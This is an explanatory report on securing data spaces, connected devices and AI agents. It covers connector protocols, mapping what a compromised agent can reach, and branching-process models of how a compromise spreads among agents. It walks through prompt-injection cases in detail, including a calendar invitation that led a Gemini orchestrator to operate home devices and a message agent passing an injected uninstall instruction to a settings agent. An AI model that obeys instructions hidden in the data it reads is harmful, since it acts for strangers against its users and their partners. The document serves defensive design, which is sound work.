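# Securing linked data spaces, connected devices and AI agents

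## What data spaces, connected devices and AI agents are, and how they are joined

A data space is an arrangement in which independent organisations exchange data under agreed rules while each keeps its own data. Connected devices are physical objects, such as thermometers and compressors, that report measurements or take commands over a network. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling other programs. Engineers in different fields developed these technologies, with different protocols and security practices. Organisations now link them, so that an agent at one company can read a sensor at another and, in some designs, change what a machine there does. An intruder can use the same links to move from one company's systems to another's.

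### One exchange in a data space

Suppose a food distributor keeps frozen fish in a cold store, a refrigerated warehouse run by another company. The distributor wants the room temperatures so it can prove to its customers that the fish stayed frozen. The warehouse operator will share them, but only with the distributor and only for quality control.

In a data space each company runs a connector, the software through which a participant offers, negotiates and transfers data. The connector's control plane checks identity and negotiates terms, and its data plane moves the data. No shared database sits in the middle. Steinbuss, Chulani and colleagues (2026), in *IDSA Rulebook*, the handbook of the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA), make this a principle: "Data does not flow through the Data Space". It travels on private channels between the participants. An exchange goes like this:

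1. The operator's connector lists the temperatures in a catalogue. The entry describes the data and carries a usage policy, which is a set of machine-readable terms for using the data, usually written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties, and each can have conditions attached, such as a purpose or an end date.
2. The distributor's connector requests the catalogue and presents credentials. These are digitally signed statements from issuers the operator trusts, for example that the distributor is a member of the data space. The operator's connector checks the signatures and whether the issuer has revoked any of the statements.
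3. The two control planes negotiate. The distributor's side requests a contract, the operator's side agrees or makes a counter-offer, and both store the final agreement. A policy decision point, the component that decides whether a usage policy allows a request, compares the credentials with the terms.
4. The operator's data plane opens a channel, and the distributor receives an address and an access token. The data then moves over an ordinary protocol such as HTTPS. Either side can suspend or end the transfer later.

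The Dataspace Protocol (DSP) standardises most of these messages. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Protocol*, it covers catalogues in DCAT (a web vocabulary for describing data sets), usage policies in ODRL, electronic contract negotiation, and how participants access the data through a transfer protocol. The Decentralized Claims Protocol (DCP) handles credentials without a central login service. Each organisation controls its own identifier and keeps its credentials in its own store, and a partner's connector fetches them with a short-lived token. The Eclipse Foundation's newer *Data Plane Signaling* specification (2026) covers the link between control plane and data plane, so that one organisation can combine parts from different suppliers.

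The credentials normally identify the company, not the program inside it that will read the data, so designers are adding separate, delegated credentials for agents.

Neither protocol had become an international standard by early September 2026. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software body, governs the specifications, and its data space working group began submitting them to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in December 2025. The IDSA's *Dataspace Protocol moves into the ISO/IEC process* (2025) noted that this was not an approval. DIN's *Information technology* (2026), a project record from the German standards institute, dates the draft of DSP to February 2026. By September the drafts, ISO/IEC DIS 26450 for DSP and DIS 26451 for DCP, were being voted on, and IDSA's *Standardization is shaping the future of data spaces* (2026) anticipated publication late in the year.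 A buyer should therefore ask which Eclipse release a connector implements, because "ISO-compliant" may not yet mean anything. The 2026 IDSA article also lists usage-control policies among the areas that still need formal work. That gap probably matters more for security than the vote does, because two connectors can agree on a policy in standard form and then enforce it differently.

### Devices, gateways and brokers

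A sensor turns a physical quantity into a number. An actuator, such as a lock, valve or compressor, changes something physical. In the cold store, the compressor drives the cooling circuit. A controller, a small dedicated computer next to the compressor, switches it on and off to hold the room at a target temperature, called the set point. Many sensors have too little power or memory for internet protocols, so they send their readings by radio or cable to a gateway, which translates them and passes them on.

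The gateway usually sends the readings to a message broker, a server that passes messages between devices and programs, often using the MQTT protocol. The gateway publishes each reading under a topic, a label such as "room 3, temperature", and the broker sends a copy to every program that has subscribed to that topic. Publishers and subscribers never connect to each other directly. Commands can travel the same way, with the controller as the subscriber. Adding another subscriber is easy, and the broker's access rules determine who can read data and who can send commands.

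A message broker mostly forwards messages, while a context broker keeps a current record of the things the messages are about. Its usual interface is NGSI-LD, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, which represents things as entities with properties and relationships. For example, room 3 has a temperature of −21 °C, belongs to a particular warehouse and has a particular compressor. Programs query and update these entities over the web, or subscribe to changes. Some installations also have an adapter that watches certain properties and turns any change into a device command. Write access to those properties then gives control of the device, which a reviewer who thinks of the context broker as a database can easily miss.

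### Agents, tools and their protocols

A tool is a function an agent can call, such as a database query, a message or a device command. The agent works in a loop run by a surrounding program, which gives the model a goal, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The model produces a request to call one tool with particular values. The program runs the call, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the process until the model produces a final answer. The model can affect the world only through this program, so the program is a natural place for checks.

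The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. An MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for its inputs. An MCP client in the agent's software fetches the list and sends tool calls to the server. Agent-to-agent protocols, the best known of which is A2A, let one agent hand a task to another, possibly at a different company, and collect the result. Each hand-over can involve delegation, which means passing limited authority from an organisation to an agent, or from one agent to another.

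IDSA's *AI and Dataspaces* describes how to combine these protocols. Organisations first use DSP and DCP to agree a contract. The agent then receives the address of an MCP server, a token and a statement of the permitted use, and its MCP client connects to the server and carries out the task. In the pattern the paper calls "dataspace first", the agent works under contracts that the companies have already agreed. It can use a copy of the data that the data plane has delivered to its own organisation, which is the easiest version to build, but the copy goes out of date. Or the provider can put an MCP server in its data plane and let the agent query live data. In the "agent first" pattern, the agent finds an offer for which its organisation has no contract, and either starts a human approval process or negotiates access itself.

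For live queries, the paper relies on an MCP client to guarantee compliance with the usage policy. That client runs on the consumer's machines, so the provider has to trust the guarantee or find a way to check it.

### The vocabulary of attack

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can try to put data or commands in, or get data out. A security perimeter is the boundary around the systems an organisation controls and treats as trusted, traditionally the edge of its network, protected by a firewall. A data space connector is a deliberate opening in that perimeter.

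A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Many trust boundaries lie inside the perimeter. Reach is the set of systems that a compromised component can read, change or command, directly or through others. A designer can calculate it for a system like the cold store.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates them. A sentence in a delivery note, addressed to whatever agent processes the note, may be enough. Firewalls and credential checks give little protection because the text can arrive through a permitted channel from a partner whose identity is genuine.

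### From the sensor to the agent and back

Suppose the distributor now has an agent watching over its fish. The operator has agreed, in a second contract, that the distributor may lower the set point of room 3 within limits. Each numbered step below crosses a trust boundary. The reading goes out:

1. *Sensor to gateway.* A thermometer in room 3 reports −17.2 °C by radio. Anyone who can enter the room can warm the sensor or replace it, and someone nearby may be able to imitate its signal.
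2. *Gateway to message broker.* The reading leaves the device network for the operator's servers. The broker checks the gateway's credentials and its right to publish on that topic. An adapter then copies the value to the context broker. The same team runs both servers in this example, so that copy crosses no boundary.
3. *Context broker to the operator's connector.* The connector faces the outside world and the context broker does not. The data plane needs to read one property of one room, and any access beyond that adds to what an intruder in the connector could see.
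4. *Operator's connector to distributor's connector.* The reading leaves the company. Until now the operator could physically withhold it. From here on the operator depends on the usage policy and on the distributor's willingness and ability to keep to it.
5. *Distributor's data store to the agent.* The value becomes part of the text the model reads. A bare number can hardly carry an instruction. A technician's note in the same record can.

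The distributor's rules require −18 °C or colder, and another delivery is due in two hours. The model selects the set-point tool with a value of −22 °C, and the command comes back:

6. *Model to tool.* Text that nobody can fully predict becomes a call with consequences. The program that runs the call can check the value and the agent's authority first.
7. *Distributor to operator.* The call arrives at the operator's command interface. A data space contract can cover this too, since, as IDSA notes, the protected resource may be a programming interface or even another agent. The operator has to keep the two permissions apart, so that a token for reading temperatures cannot change them.
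8. *Command interface to the device network.* The operator's server publishes the command to the message broker, and the gateway delivers it to the controller. A fault here can affect every room whose controller listens to the same broker.
9. *Controller to compressor.* A number becomes a running motor. If the controller has fixed limits on temperature and on how often the compressor may start, those limits hold even when everything upstream has failed.

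Neither company can see the whole route. The operator can inspect the sensor, the servers and the compressor, but not the step where the distributor's model reads the data and selects an action. Even if the distributor logs everything its agent does, it cannot tell whether someone has warmed the thermometer with their hand.

### Why organisations make these links

Organisations join these systems mostly because the links save work. The distributor gets its proof of temperature without phone calls and spreadsheets, the operator answers fewer queries, and an agent can react at three in the morning. A manufacturer with live data can often repair a compressor before it breaks. In the European Union there is also a legal reason, the Data Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), which has applied since 12 September 2025.

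The Act gives rights to the user of a connected product, meaning whoever owns, rents or leases it. In the example, the cold-store operator is the user of its refrigeration equipment, and the manufacturer is the data holder if it collects the readings on its own server. Where the user cannot get the data directly, the data holder must provide its readily available data free of charge, at the same quality it has itself and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time. At the user's request, it must also provide the data to a third party, though the very large platforms known as gatekeepers under EU competition rules cannot be that third party. Manufacturers must also design products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that the data is accessible to the user by default, and directly where relevant and feasible. According to *data access*, from the German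 regulator Bundesnetzagentur, direct access means that the user can fetch the data from the device or a server without any further action by the data holder.

For a security designer a few details of the Act matter a good deal:

- The access duty concerns data. It obliges nobody to accept commands, so the route back to the compressor remains a choice.
- The Act's references to connected products include virtual assistants that interact with them. Its definition of such an assistant, software that acts on requests and "controls the functions of connected products", is wide enough to take in many agents.
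- User and data holder may restrict access by contract on security grounds only if it could undermine the product's legal security requirements, with serious adverse effects on people's health, safety or security. A general worry about a larger attack surface would probably not qualify.
- A data holder may keep logs of the user's access only as far as it needs them to carry out the request and to secure and maintain its infrastructure.

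The European Commission has proposed amendments to the Data Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which was planned for February according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. An earlier Council draft would have made it easier for data holders to refuse access to protect trade secrets. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, they would no longer have had to show "exceptional circumstances", and serious economic damage would have had to be "likely" instead of "highly likely". The draft kept the basic duty to share data. In early December 2026 the Act still applied unamended.

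### How much of this is in use

The components are at very different stages of maturity. Message brokers and gateways are everyday industrial equipment, and agents that call tools are in ordinary commercial use. Data spaces are younger. Some are already operating, including Catena-X in the car industry, which opened in 2023. Steinbuss and colleagues describe a working open-source framework, Eclipse Dataspace Components, that implements both DSP and DCP. But much of the work is still done in publicly funded projects such as DS2, which the European Commission funds to connect data spaces across industries. DS2's *Trusted data exchange across sectors* presents use cases in Romanian city monitoring, Slovenian air quality and precision agriculture. European standards bodies have until 2027 to deliver the seven data space documents that the Commission requested under the Data Act.

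Agents inside data spaces are further behind. IDSA's account is almost entirely about what agents could do and reports no working deployments or figures. The full chain in the cold-store example, in which a partner's agent reads data across a data space and commands a machine at the other end, is best regarded as a design that some organisations are piloting. Of the two patterns, dataspace-first is closer to routine use because it needs only contracts that people have already signed. An agent that negotiates its own access needs a provider that supports direct negotiation. If the data space's rules do not allow that, the agent has to stop and wait for a human to join on its organisation's behalf.

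## Mapping what one compromised agent can reach

A temperature reading that goes from the thermometer to the agent and back to the compressor follows one path through a linked system. An intruder who takes over the agent can use every path open to it, including paths nobody has had a reason to use before. A reviewer therefore needs a map of the whole system to work out what the agent can reach. Most of the effort goes into finding out what exists, and calculating the agent's reach from the finished map is quick.

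### Listing the parts

Mapping what a compromised agent can reach starts with listing its components. Threat modellers often draw a data-flow diagram, which consists of external entities, data flows, processes and data stores (*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, 2026). But drawing an agent as one "process" hides too much. The inventory format in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) has separate entries for the agent's identity and role, its code, its model and each of its tools. It also has entries for things that exist only while the agent runs, such as its current goal and the model's current input text. Separate entries are useful because different people control these parts. For example, a model supplier can replace the model without anyone changing the code.

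The next step is to list every password, token, key and certificate the agent holds, with its issuer, its expiry date and what it opens. A credential may open much more than the agent uses it for. For example, a message-broker account created to read data from room 3 may open every topic on the site.

Only the last list, which covers every source of text an agent reads, is missing from older methods. It includes obvious sources such as e-mails and delivery notes, but also tool descriptions from an MCP server, error messages, file names, comment fields in device records, replies from other agents and the agent's own saved notes. The list should also record who can put text into each source.

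### Drawing the graph

The components become the nodes of a directed graph, and three types of edge connect them:

- A *data edge* runs from A to B if content from A gets into B.
- A *command edge* runs from A to B if A can make B do something in normal operation.
- An *authority edge* runs from A to B if A holds, or can obtain, a credential that B accepts, even if no program uses it today.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a simpler graph with one type of edge, which means that one source has permission to access or influence another. In its example, a user may open their own calendar but not a colleague's. The agent is also a node with its own edges, so if one agent serves both users, the graph contains a path from the first user through the agent to the colleague's calendar, even though there is no direct edge. *AgentLens* (2026), a method for auditing agents,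 separates invocation, data flow and control flow. Separate edge types are worth the extra work because a compromise spreads differently along each.

Here is part of the map for the distributor's agent:

| From | To | Edge | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician's note | Distributor's agent | Data | Another company's staff write the text |
| Agent's saved notes | Same agent, next session | Data | Old text returns as if it were reliable |
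| Distributor's agent | Set-point tool | Command | Model output becomes an action |
| Distributor's agent | Operator's command interface | Authority | One company's token opens another's system |
| Command interface | Message broker | Command | Servers to device network |

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, supplies a usable checklist of boundaries to mark. It covers the points where outside content enters the model's context, where retrieved documents reach the agent, and where memory passes into a new session. It also includes the boundaries between an agent and its tools, the program that runs it, and other agents. Reviewers can easily overlook the boundary between a public tool registry and the developer who installs a tool from it, because the installation happens before the agent runs.

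### Computing the reach

The reach of a component follows from a search through the graph:

1. Put the compromised component on a list of controlled components.
2. For each component on the list, follow its edges and note what an intruder could read, change or command from there.
3. Add a further component to the list if the intruder could administer it, or if it is an agent that reads text the intruder could write.
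4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops growing.

The search always ends because the list only grows and the system has a finite number of components. Repeating the search for every component shows which ones deserve the most protection.

Step 3 distinguishes command from control. An intruder can command a compressor controller that accepts only a set point, but cannot use it to attack anything else. Prompt injection makes any data edge that ends at an agent a possible command edge, and a map that omits this will make the system look much safer than it is. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes a measure similar to reach, called the blast radius. In its graph-based form, this is the set of all resources a subject can access in a permission graph. Reach is wider because it also includes whatever the intruder can get other agents to do.

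*AgentLens* records an agent's built-in safeguards as constraints on whether a path is feasible. A reviewer can approximate this by running the search twice, first ignoring every safeguard and then including only those enforced by a program outside the model. The difference between the two results shows how much safety depends on those programs. A line in the agent's prompt telling it to ignore strangers should not count as a safeguard in either run.

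It also helps to start at the compressor and follow the edges in reverse, which gives every text source that could influence it. This list is often the best thing to show a refrigeration engineer, who may not expect it to include the comment field of a delivery form.

### Counting the cold store

Suppose the warehouse operator now runs an agent of its own to manage the whole site. The agent holds access to 120 sensors, 12 compressor controllers and 8 data agreements with partners. An intruder who controls it reaches

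120 + 12 + 8 = 140 endpoints.

These numbers are illustrative. The total counts a thermometer the same as a compressor, so the breakdown is more informative. The intruder can read from 120 endpoints, operate machinery through 12, and reach other companies' data through 8. Tampering with the machinery could ruin the stock, while access to the other companies' data could turn a local incident into one that eight partners have to investigate.

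The total is also only a lower bound, because it comes from the agent's access list and not from a search for indirect routes. Suppose the agent writes to a maintenance log, and a second agent reads that log and operates six dock doors. The first agent's access list still has 140 entries, because it has no credential for the doors. But an intruder who controls the first agent can write an instruction in the log, and the second agent may act on it. That raises the reach to 146 endpoints.

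### Attack surface and its blind spot

Security engineers already have a formal measure of exposure. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, define a system's attack surface as the resources an attacker can use to attack it, and group these into three sets:

- *entry points and exit points*, the functions through which data enters or leaves the system, directly or through another function
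- *channels*, such as network connections, by which an attacker can invoke those functions
- *untrusted data items*, such as files that an attacker can write and the system later reads, or the reverse

A technician's note fits the last set well, although the definition is older than language-model agents.

To measure the attack surface, an analyst gives each resource a ratio of damage potential to effort. For a function, the damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs before using it. The analyst then adds up the ratios within each of the three sets. The method assumes that every resource has an exploitable flaw, whether or not anyone has found it, so the totals do not measure code quality. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) had already stressed this in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*. When Manadhata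 and Wing measured two file transfer programs, the one whose developers had rebuilt it for security did have the lower total for functions.

The measure works less well when separately permitted steps combine. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a user who asks a message agent to read a new text. The text contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall an application, and the message agent passes it on. The user is allowed to ask for messages, the message agent is allowed to contact the settings agent, and the settings agent is allowed to remove applications. Together, these permissions let a stranger who has the user's phone number remove software.

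In an example with invented scores, the message reader has a damage potential of 1 and an effort of 1, since anyone can send a text. The settings function has a damage potential of 10 and an effort of 10, since only a trusted agent can call it. Each has a damage-to-effort ratio of 1, so the total is 2, which looks harmless. But an attacker who reaches the settings function through the message reader can do damage of 10 for an effort of 1. The sum doesn't include that route's ratio of 10.

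The definition allows for chains. A function that receives outside data through another function counts as an indirect entry point, so the settings function would be on the list. The chains are lost in the scoring, and some were also missed in practical measurements. In 2007 Manadhata and colleagues found no tool that could trace indirect entry points automatically, and they described their results as under-approximations. The measure is still good for its intended purpose of comparing similar systems, such as two releases of the same connector. For a system of connectors, brokers and agents, the graph search is better.

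### Spread from one agent to the next

The search assumes that any agent that reads hostile text will obey it. That is a sensible worst case, but some agents won't, so a designer may want to know how far a compromise would spread on average.

Suppose each compromised agent contacts *n* new partners, and each partner falls with probability *p*. The first agent then compromises *np* others on average, those compromise (*np*)² between them, and so on. Including the first agent, the mean total is

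1 + *np* + (*np*)² + … = 1/(1 − *np*), as long as *np* is below 1.

At 1 or above, the sum has no finite value. With illustrative numbers:

| Partners contacted (*n*) | Chance each falls (*p*) | *np* | Mean total compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 | Growth without a finite mean |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Raising susceptibility (*p*) by two percentage points turns a small incident into an open-ended one, and halving the number of contacts (*n*) more than reverses the change. A designer can usually set *n* directly by deciding which agents may talk to which, but nobody can set *p* with much confidence because it depends on how a model responds to text that an attacker has not written yet.

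Outcomes vary widely around these means by chance. At *n* = 20 and *p* = 0.04, the compromise stops at the first agent 44% of the time, and a minority of cases that spread much further raise the average to 5. At *p* = 0.06, about two outbreaks in three still die out by chance, so a system above the threshold can survive several incidents and look safe.

The mathematics comes from branching processes, in which each member of one generation independently produces a random number of members of the next. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, by Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, applied it to internet worms such as Code Red and Slammer. There *n* is the number of addresses an infected computer scans and *p* is the share of them that are vulnerable, so capping the scans contains the worm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses the same process for a single compromised agent among trading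 agents. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) derives the same mean for agents that create further agents, counting only the children that inherit authority. An agent could therefore create many children and stay below the threshold, as long as few of them inherit authority.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and most of them fail somewhere in a real deployment:

- *All agents are alike.* In practice a few well-connected agents can do most of the spreading, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found by experiment.
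- *Every contact is new, and there are always more agents.* A site with 60 agents cannot have an infinite outbreak. Above the threshold, the spread slows as it runs out of agents.
- *Nobody intervenes.* Cutting off compromised agents lowers the number each one can contact.
- *Each attempt succeeds or fails independently.* This is probably the most dangerous assumption. Suppose all the agents run the same model, and 4% of hostile texts work on it while 96% do not. The average *p* is still 0.04. But a text that works once works on all 20 partners and then on all of theirs, so the reassuring mean of 5 describes neither outcome.

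*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the threshold has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be determined from a benchmark of single attacks.

Shared channels deserve particular attention because, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out, when every agent reads every post on a forum, each agent is in contact with all the others. In one simulated stock market with such a forum, even the most resistant model tested crossed the threshold once there were more than ten agents. A tenfold increase in the number of readers cancels out a tenfold improvement in resistance. In the cold store, a comment field in the context broker would be such a forum if every agent read it.

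Two groups of agents that are each safe alone can also cross the threshold when they are joined. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with networked agents and more isolated ones. Each compromised networked agent compromises, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. Within either group the figure is below 1, yet the combined growth factor per round (the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix) is 1.09. In the paper's second example, isolating messages, quarantining imports and removing compromised agents faster reduce it to 0.38, without any of the four figures reaching zero. Two companies in a data space could therefore each test their own agents and correctly find that an outbreak would die out, yet have a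 combined system in which it would grow after they sign a contract and connect their agents.

### An older threshold: the smart-lamp worm

Thresholds of this kind were a concern for connected devices well before anyone attached agents to them. *IoT Goes Nuclear*, by Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, showed that an attacker could take over Philips Hue smart lamps by radio and load altered software onto them. All lamps of a type shared one secret key for software updates, so a method that worked on one worked on the rest. The researchers took over lamps from a moving car and from a drone, using altered software that changed only a version label. They calculated how a worm could spread across a city but did not test one at that scale.

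They asked how many lamps a city needs before an infection can jump from neighbour to neighbour right across it. Percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points join into one connected cluster, gives the critical number as

*N* = 1.128 *A* / (π(*D*/2)²),

where *A* is the area of the city and *D* the distance over which one lamp can infect another. For Paris, with 105 square kilometres and a range of 100 metres, *N* comes to about 15,000 lamps. Ronen and colleagues thought the city had almost certainly passed that number already.

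At this density each lamp has about 4.5 others in range, whereas the branching formula would put the threshold at one new victim per lamp. The figures differ because a lamp's neighbours are mostly neighbours of the lamp that infected it, so many contacts reach lamps that are already infected. Members of a supply chain also tend to deal with each other, and to the extent that they do, the branching formula overestimates how easily an attack spreads among them. Unlike lamps, however, agents are not limited by radio range.

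The estimate is also very sensitive to *D*. Philips engineers told the researchers that the effective range can be under 30 metres in a dense city. At 30 metres, the formula gives nearly 170,000 lamps, eleven times as many. Philips has since fixed the takeover flaw, according to Ronen and colleagues.

### What threat analyses of data spaces found

Two published studies apply STRIDE to data spaces. STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (impersonation), tampering, repudiation (actions nobody can trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst goes through a diagram of the system and asks which of the six apply at each element or trust boundary.

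*Enhancing Security in International Data Spaces* (Gavric, Shalaginov and colleagues, 2024) examines the planned final version of IDSA's test installation. It draws trust boundaries around the testing software, the endpoints and connectors, the logging and participant services, the certificate authority, and the service that issues identity tokens. Of the 22 weaknesses it lists, the most are in the endpoints and connectors, which face the public internet (eight according to the text, six in the table). The causes are familiar from other systems: infected user devices, stolen sessions, hijacked phone numbers, backdoors in open-source software, badly managed keys, and floods of traffic.

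*Exploiting Data Spaces to Enable Privacy Preserving Data Exchange* (Coppolino, De Crecchio et al., 2024) studies a data space for sharing electricity-grid data across borders. It gives different kinds of participant separate trust boundaries, assuming that they do not inherently trust one another. This is a better starting point for a data space than one boundary around all endpoints. The paper also matches 14 types of asset, from smart meters to grid control systems, with STRIDE threats.

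Neither study covers AI agents. The "agents" in Gavric and colleagues' diagram are test programs that imitate connectors. The tables in both studies would need substantial changes to cover a language-model agent. Gavric and colleagues list no elevation-of-privilege weakness at the endpoints because role-based access control enforces the right permissions, but an agent with the right role can still act on text written by a stranger. They also list no repudiation weakness there because the system keeps logs, but an ordinary log would record the agent's call and not whose text prompted it. The energy study lists spoofing and information disclosure as threats for outside data sources such as weather services, but not tampering. For an agent that reads such a feed, altered text from the genuine source may be the main danger.

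The studies also leave out likelihoods. Gavric and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they worked from a high-level diagram of an unfinished system and that any probabilities would have been guesses. Apart from one attack tree for impersonation at the endpoints, neither study follows an attack from one asset to the next. This is partly a limit of the method, since filling in a table row by row doesn't prompt analysts to notice when two entries that are harmless on their own form a harmful path together.

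*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and misuse of memory. The analyst can then include these attacks in the table, but would still need the graph to find the paths. The European Union's research funders also invite proposals that secure devices, cloud, AI computing and data spaces together, in CORDIS's *Secure Computing Continuum (IoT, Edge, Cloud, Data spaces)*.

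### Does linking always add risk?

Much of the literature suggests that adding capabilities or connections to a system enlarges its attack surface. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, hold that expanding an agent's capabilities directly increases its attack surface. *Recommendations for Cybersecurity*, from the European computing research network HiPEAC, warns that joining devices, clouds and digital twins offers attackers "a particularly large attack surface", and that intruders can hide among the many components and move between them before striking their real target. Manadhata and Wing state a theorem about two systems that are equal except that one has all the other's attack-surface resources and at least one more. Every attack possible on the smaller system is also possible on the larger one, which is open to at least one further attack.

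However, the theorem covers only additions, and a company that joins a data space may be replacing existing arrangements. Coppolino and colleagues argue for this, with exchanges that used to run over separate arrangements passing through connectors instead, under policies the participants have defined. If the old arrangements disappear, neither system's resources include all of the other's, so the theorem doesn't apply.

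Suppose the warehouse operator serves its eight partners over 24 old links, such as file servers, mailboxes and shared passwords. Each link has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, and a compromised link exposes one partner's data. The operator then replaces them all with a single connector, which has a 5% chance of being compromised and would expose the data of all eight partners.

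| | 24 old links | One connector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any compromise in a year | 38% | 5% |
| Average number of partner exposures | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Chance of exposing all eight partners | Practically zero | 5% |

The connector does better on the first two rows but much worse on the third, and an operator who could not survive losing all eight partners' trust at once might reasonably keep the links. Manadhata and Wing noticed the same problem in their own measure. A system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 scores worse than a system with one entry point of ratio 999, although the first is intuitively more secure. They did not expect such extremes when comparing similar systems, but replacing many small links with one guarded connector produces exactly this comparison. Separate credentials for each agreement would help, because an intruder in the connector would not automatically hold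 all eight. HiPEAC's proposal that critical infrastructure include "archipelago" systems, parts that can keep running on their own when the rest is under attack, would also help.

The general claim is therefore wrong, but the reply to it holds only under two conditions. First, the operator has to close the old links, which tend to stay open after the projects meant to replace them have ended. If they do stay open, the connector only adds a route, and the theorem applies in full. Second, the guard on the new route has to check for the attack in question, and a connector's credential checks do not catch prompt injection.

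It helps to assess the connector and the agent separately. Replacing unmanaged links with a connector can reduce risk, but giving an agent access through that connector usually adds paths, unless the agent replaces something worse, such as a script with an administrator's password. Drawing the map before and after the change, and counting the outside text sources with a path to the compressors each time, will show the effect on a particular system better than any general rule.

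## How a compromise crosses from one system to another

The search for what an agent can reach treats every edge on the map as equally usable. Attackers and researchers have crossed several kinds of edge in real products, and how they did it helps a designer decide which edges to cut first. Some crossings were ordinary access control failures in which the AI hardly mattered. Others worked only because a language model followed instructions in text that it should have treated as data.

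### From an outsider's text to a household device

The best-documented crossing from text to machinery began with a calendar invitation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They assumed an attacker with a laptop, the victim's e-mail address and no expertise in attacking AI models, and they ran every test on their own accounts. The attack on home devices went as follows:

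1. The attacker sends an invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini. Under some calendar settings, the event appears in the victim's calendar before the victim has accepted it.
2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's events. An orchestrator, the model that plans the work, calls a calendar agent, which returns the event titles, including the hostile one.
3. The hostile title is now part of the conversation. It tells the model to wait until the user types an ordinary word such as "thanks".
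4. The victim thanks Gemini. The orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, which turns on the boiler, opens the windows or switches on the lights.

Google had anticipated part of this, so it let only the orchestrator start another agent and kept each agent's working text private. But the orchestrator received every agent's output, so the calendar agent could influence the home agent without contacting it.

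*The Promptware Kill Chain (2026)* applies the stages of a conventional intrusion to a variant that streamed the victim's video through Zoom. The calendar invitation gives the attacker initial access, and a new "role" for the model takes it beyond its task. The event stays in the calendar, where a later question may trigger the attack again, although not reliably. Cleaning up the attack therefore requires deleting the event as well as closing the conversation.

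To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for cars. The impact of an attack is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Most of the attacks scored 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction. The average is 2.5, and "very likely" starts at 2.4. A matrix then combines impact and likelihood:

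| Outcome | Risk without defences | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video, stealing e-mails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler or lights, locating the user, abusive speech | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

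The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to mount and includes no measured success rate. Nassi and colleagues say 73% of the threats are rated high or worse, but the count from their list is 10 out of 14, or 71%. They describe no experiment of their own for two of the 14, disinformation and the worm.

The right-hand column needs more caution because it estimates the effect of the researchers' proposed defences rather than reporting a retest. They assume that, with these defences, an attacker would need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialised processors and several months of preparation. The six scores average 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" category, which ends at 1.2. If a capable AI model cut the preparation to less than a month, the average would rise to 1.33, and the risk rating for opening the windows would rise from medium to high.

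The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days, met them in March and sent a statement in June. By then it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect prompt injection. Google said it had tested these measures extensively in-house. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

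The orchestrator should not have been free to call the home agent after reading an outsider's text. Nassi and colleagues propose a rule against this, along with user confirmation for operations that involve outside data. The rule has to cover the rest of the conversation, because the harmful command came one turn after the calendar query. Accepting invitations only from known senders would have stopped a stranger, but probably not a spouse or colleague, both of whom the study counts among the likely attackers. A technician's note in the cold store poses the same problem, since it comes from a known partner.

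### From one agent vendor to hundreds of its customers

Drift is a sales chat agent from the company Salesloft. Businesses connected it to their customer records in Salesforce and sometimes to their e-mail. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens, which let a program act in an account without the owner's password. In August 2025 an attacker stole some of these tokens and used them to enter the businesses' systems directly. Google's published account does not describe the attacker tricking the agent's model.

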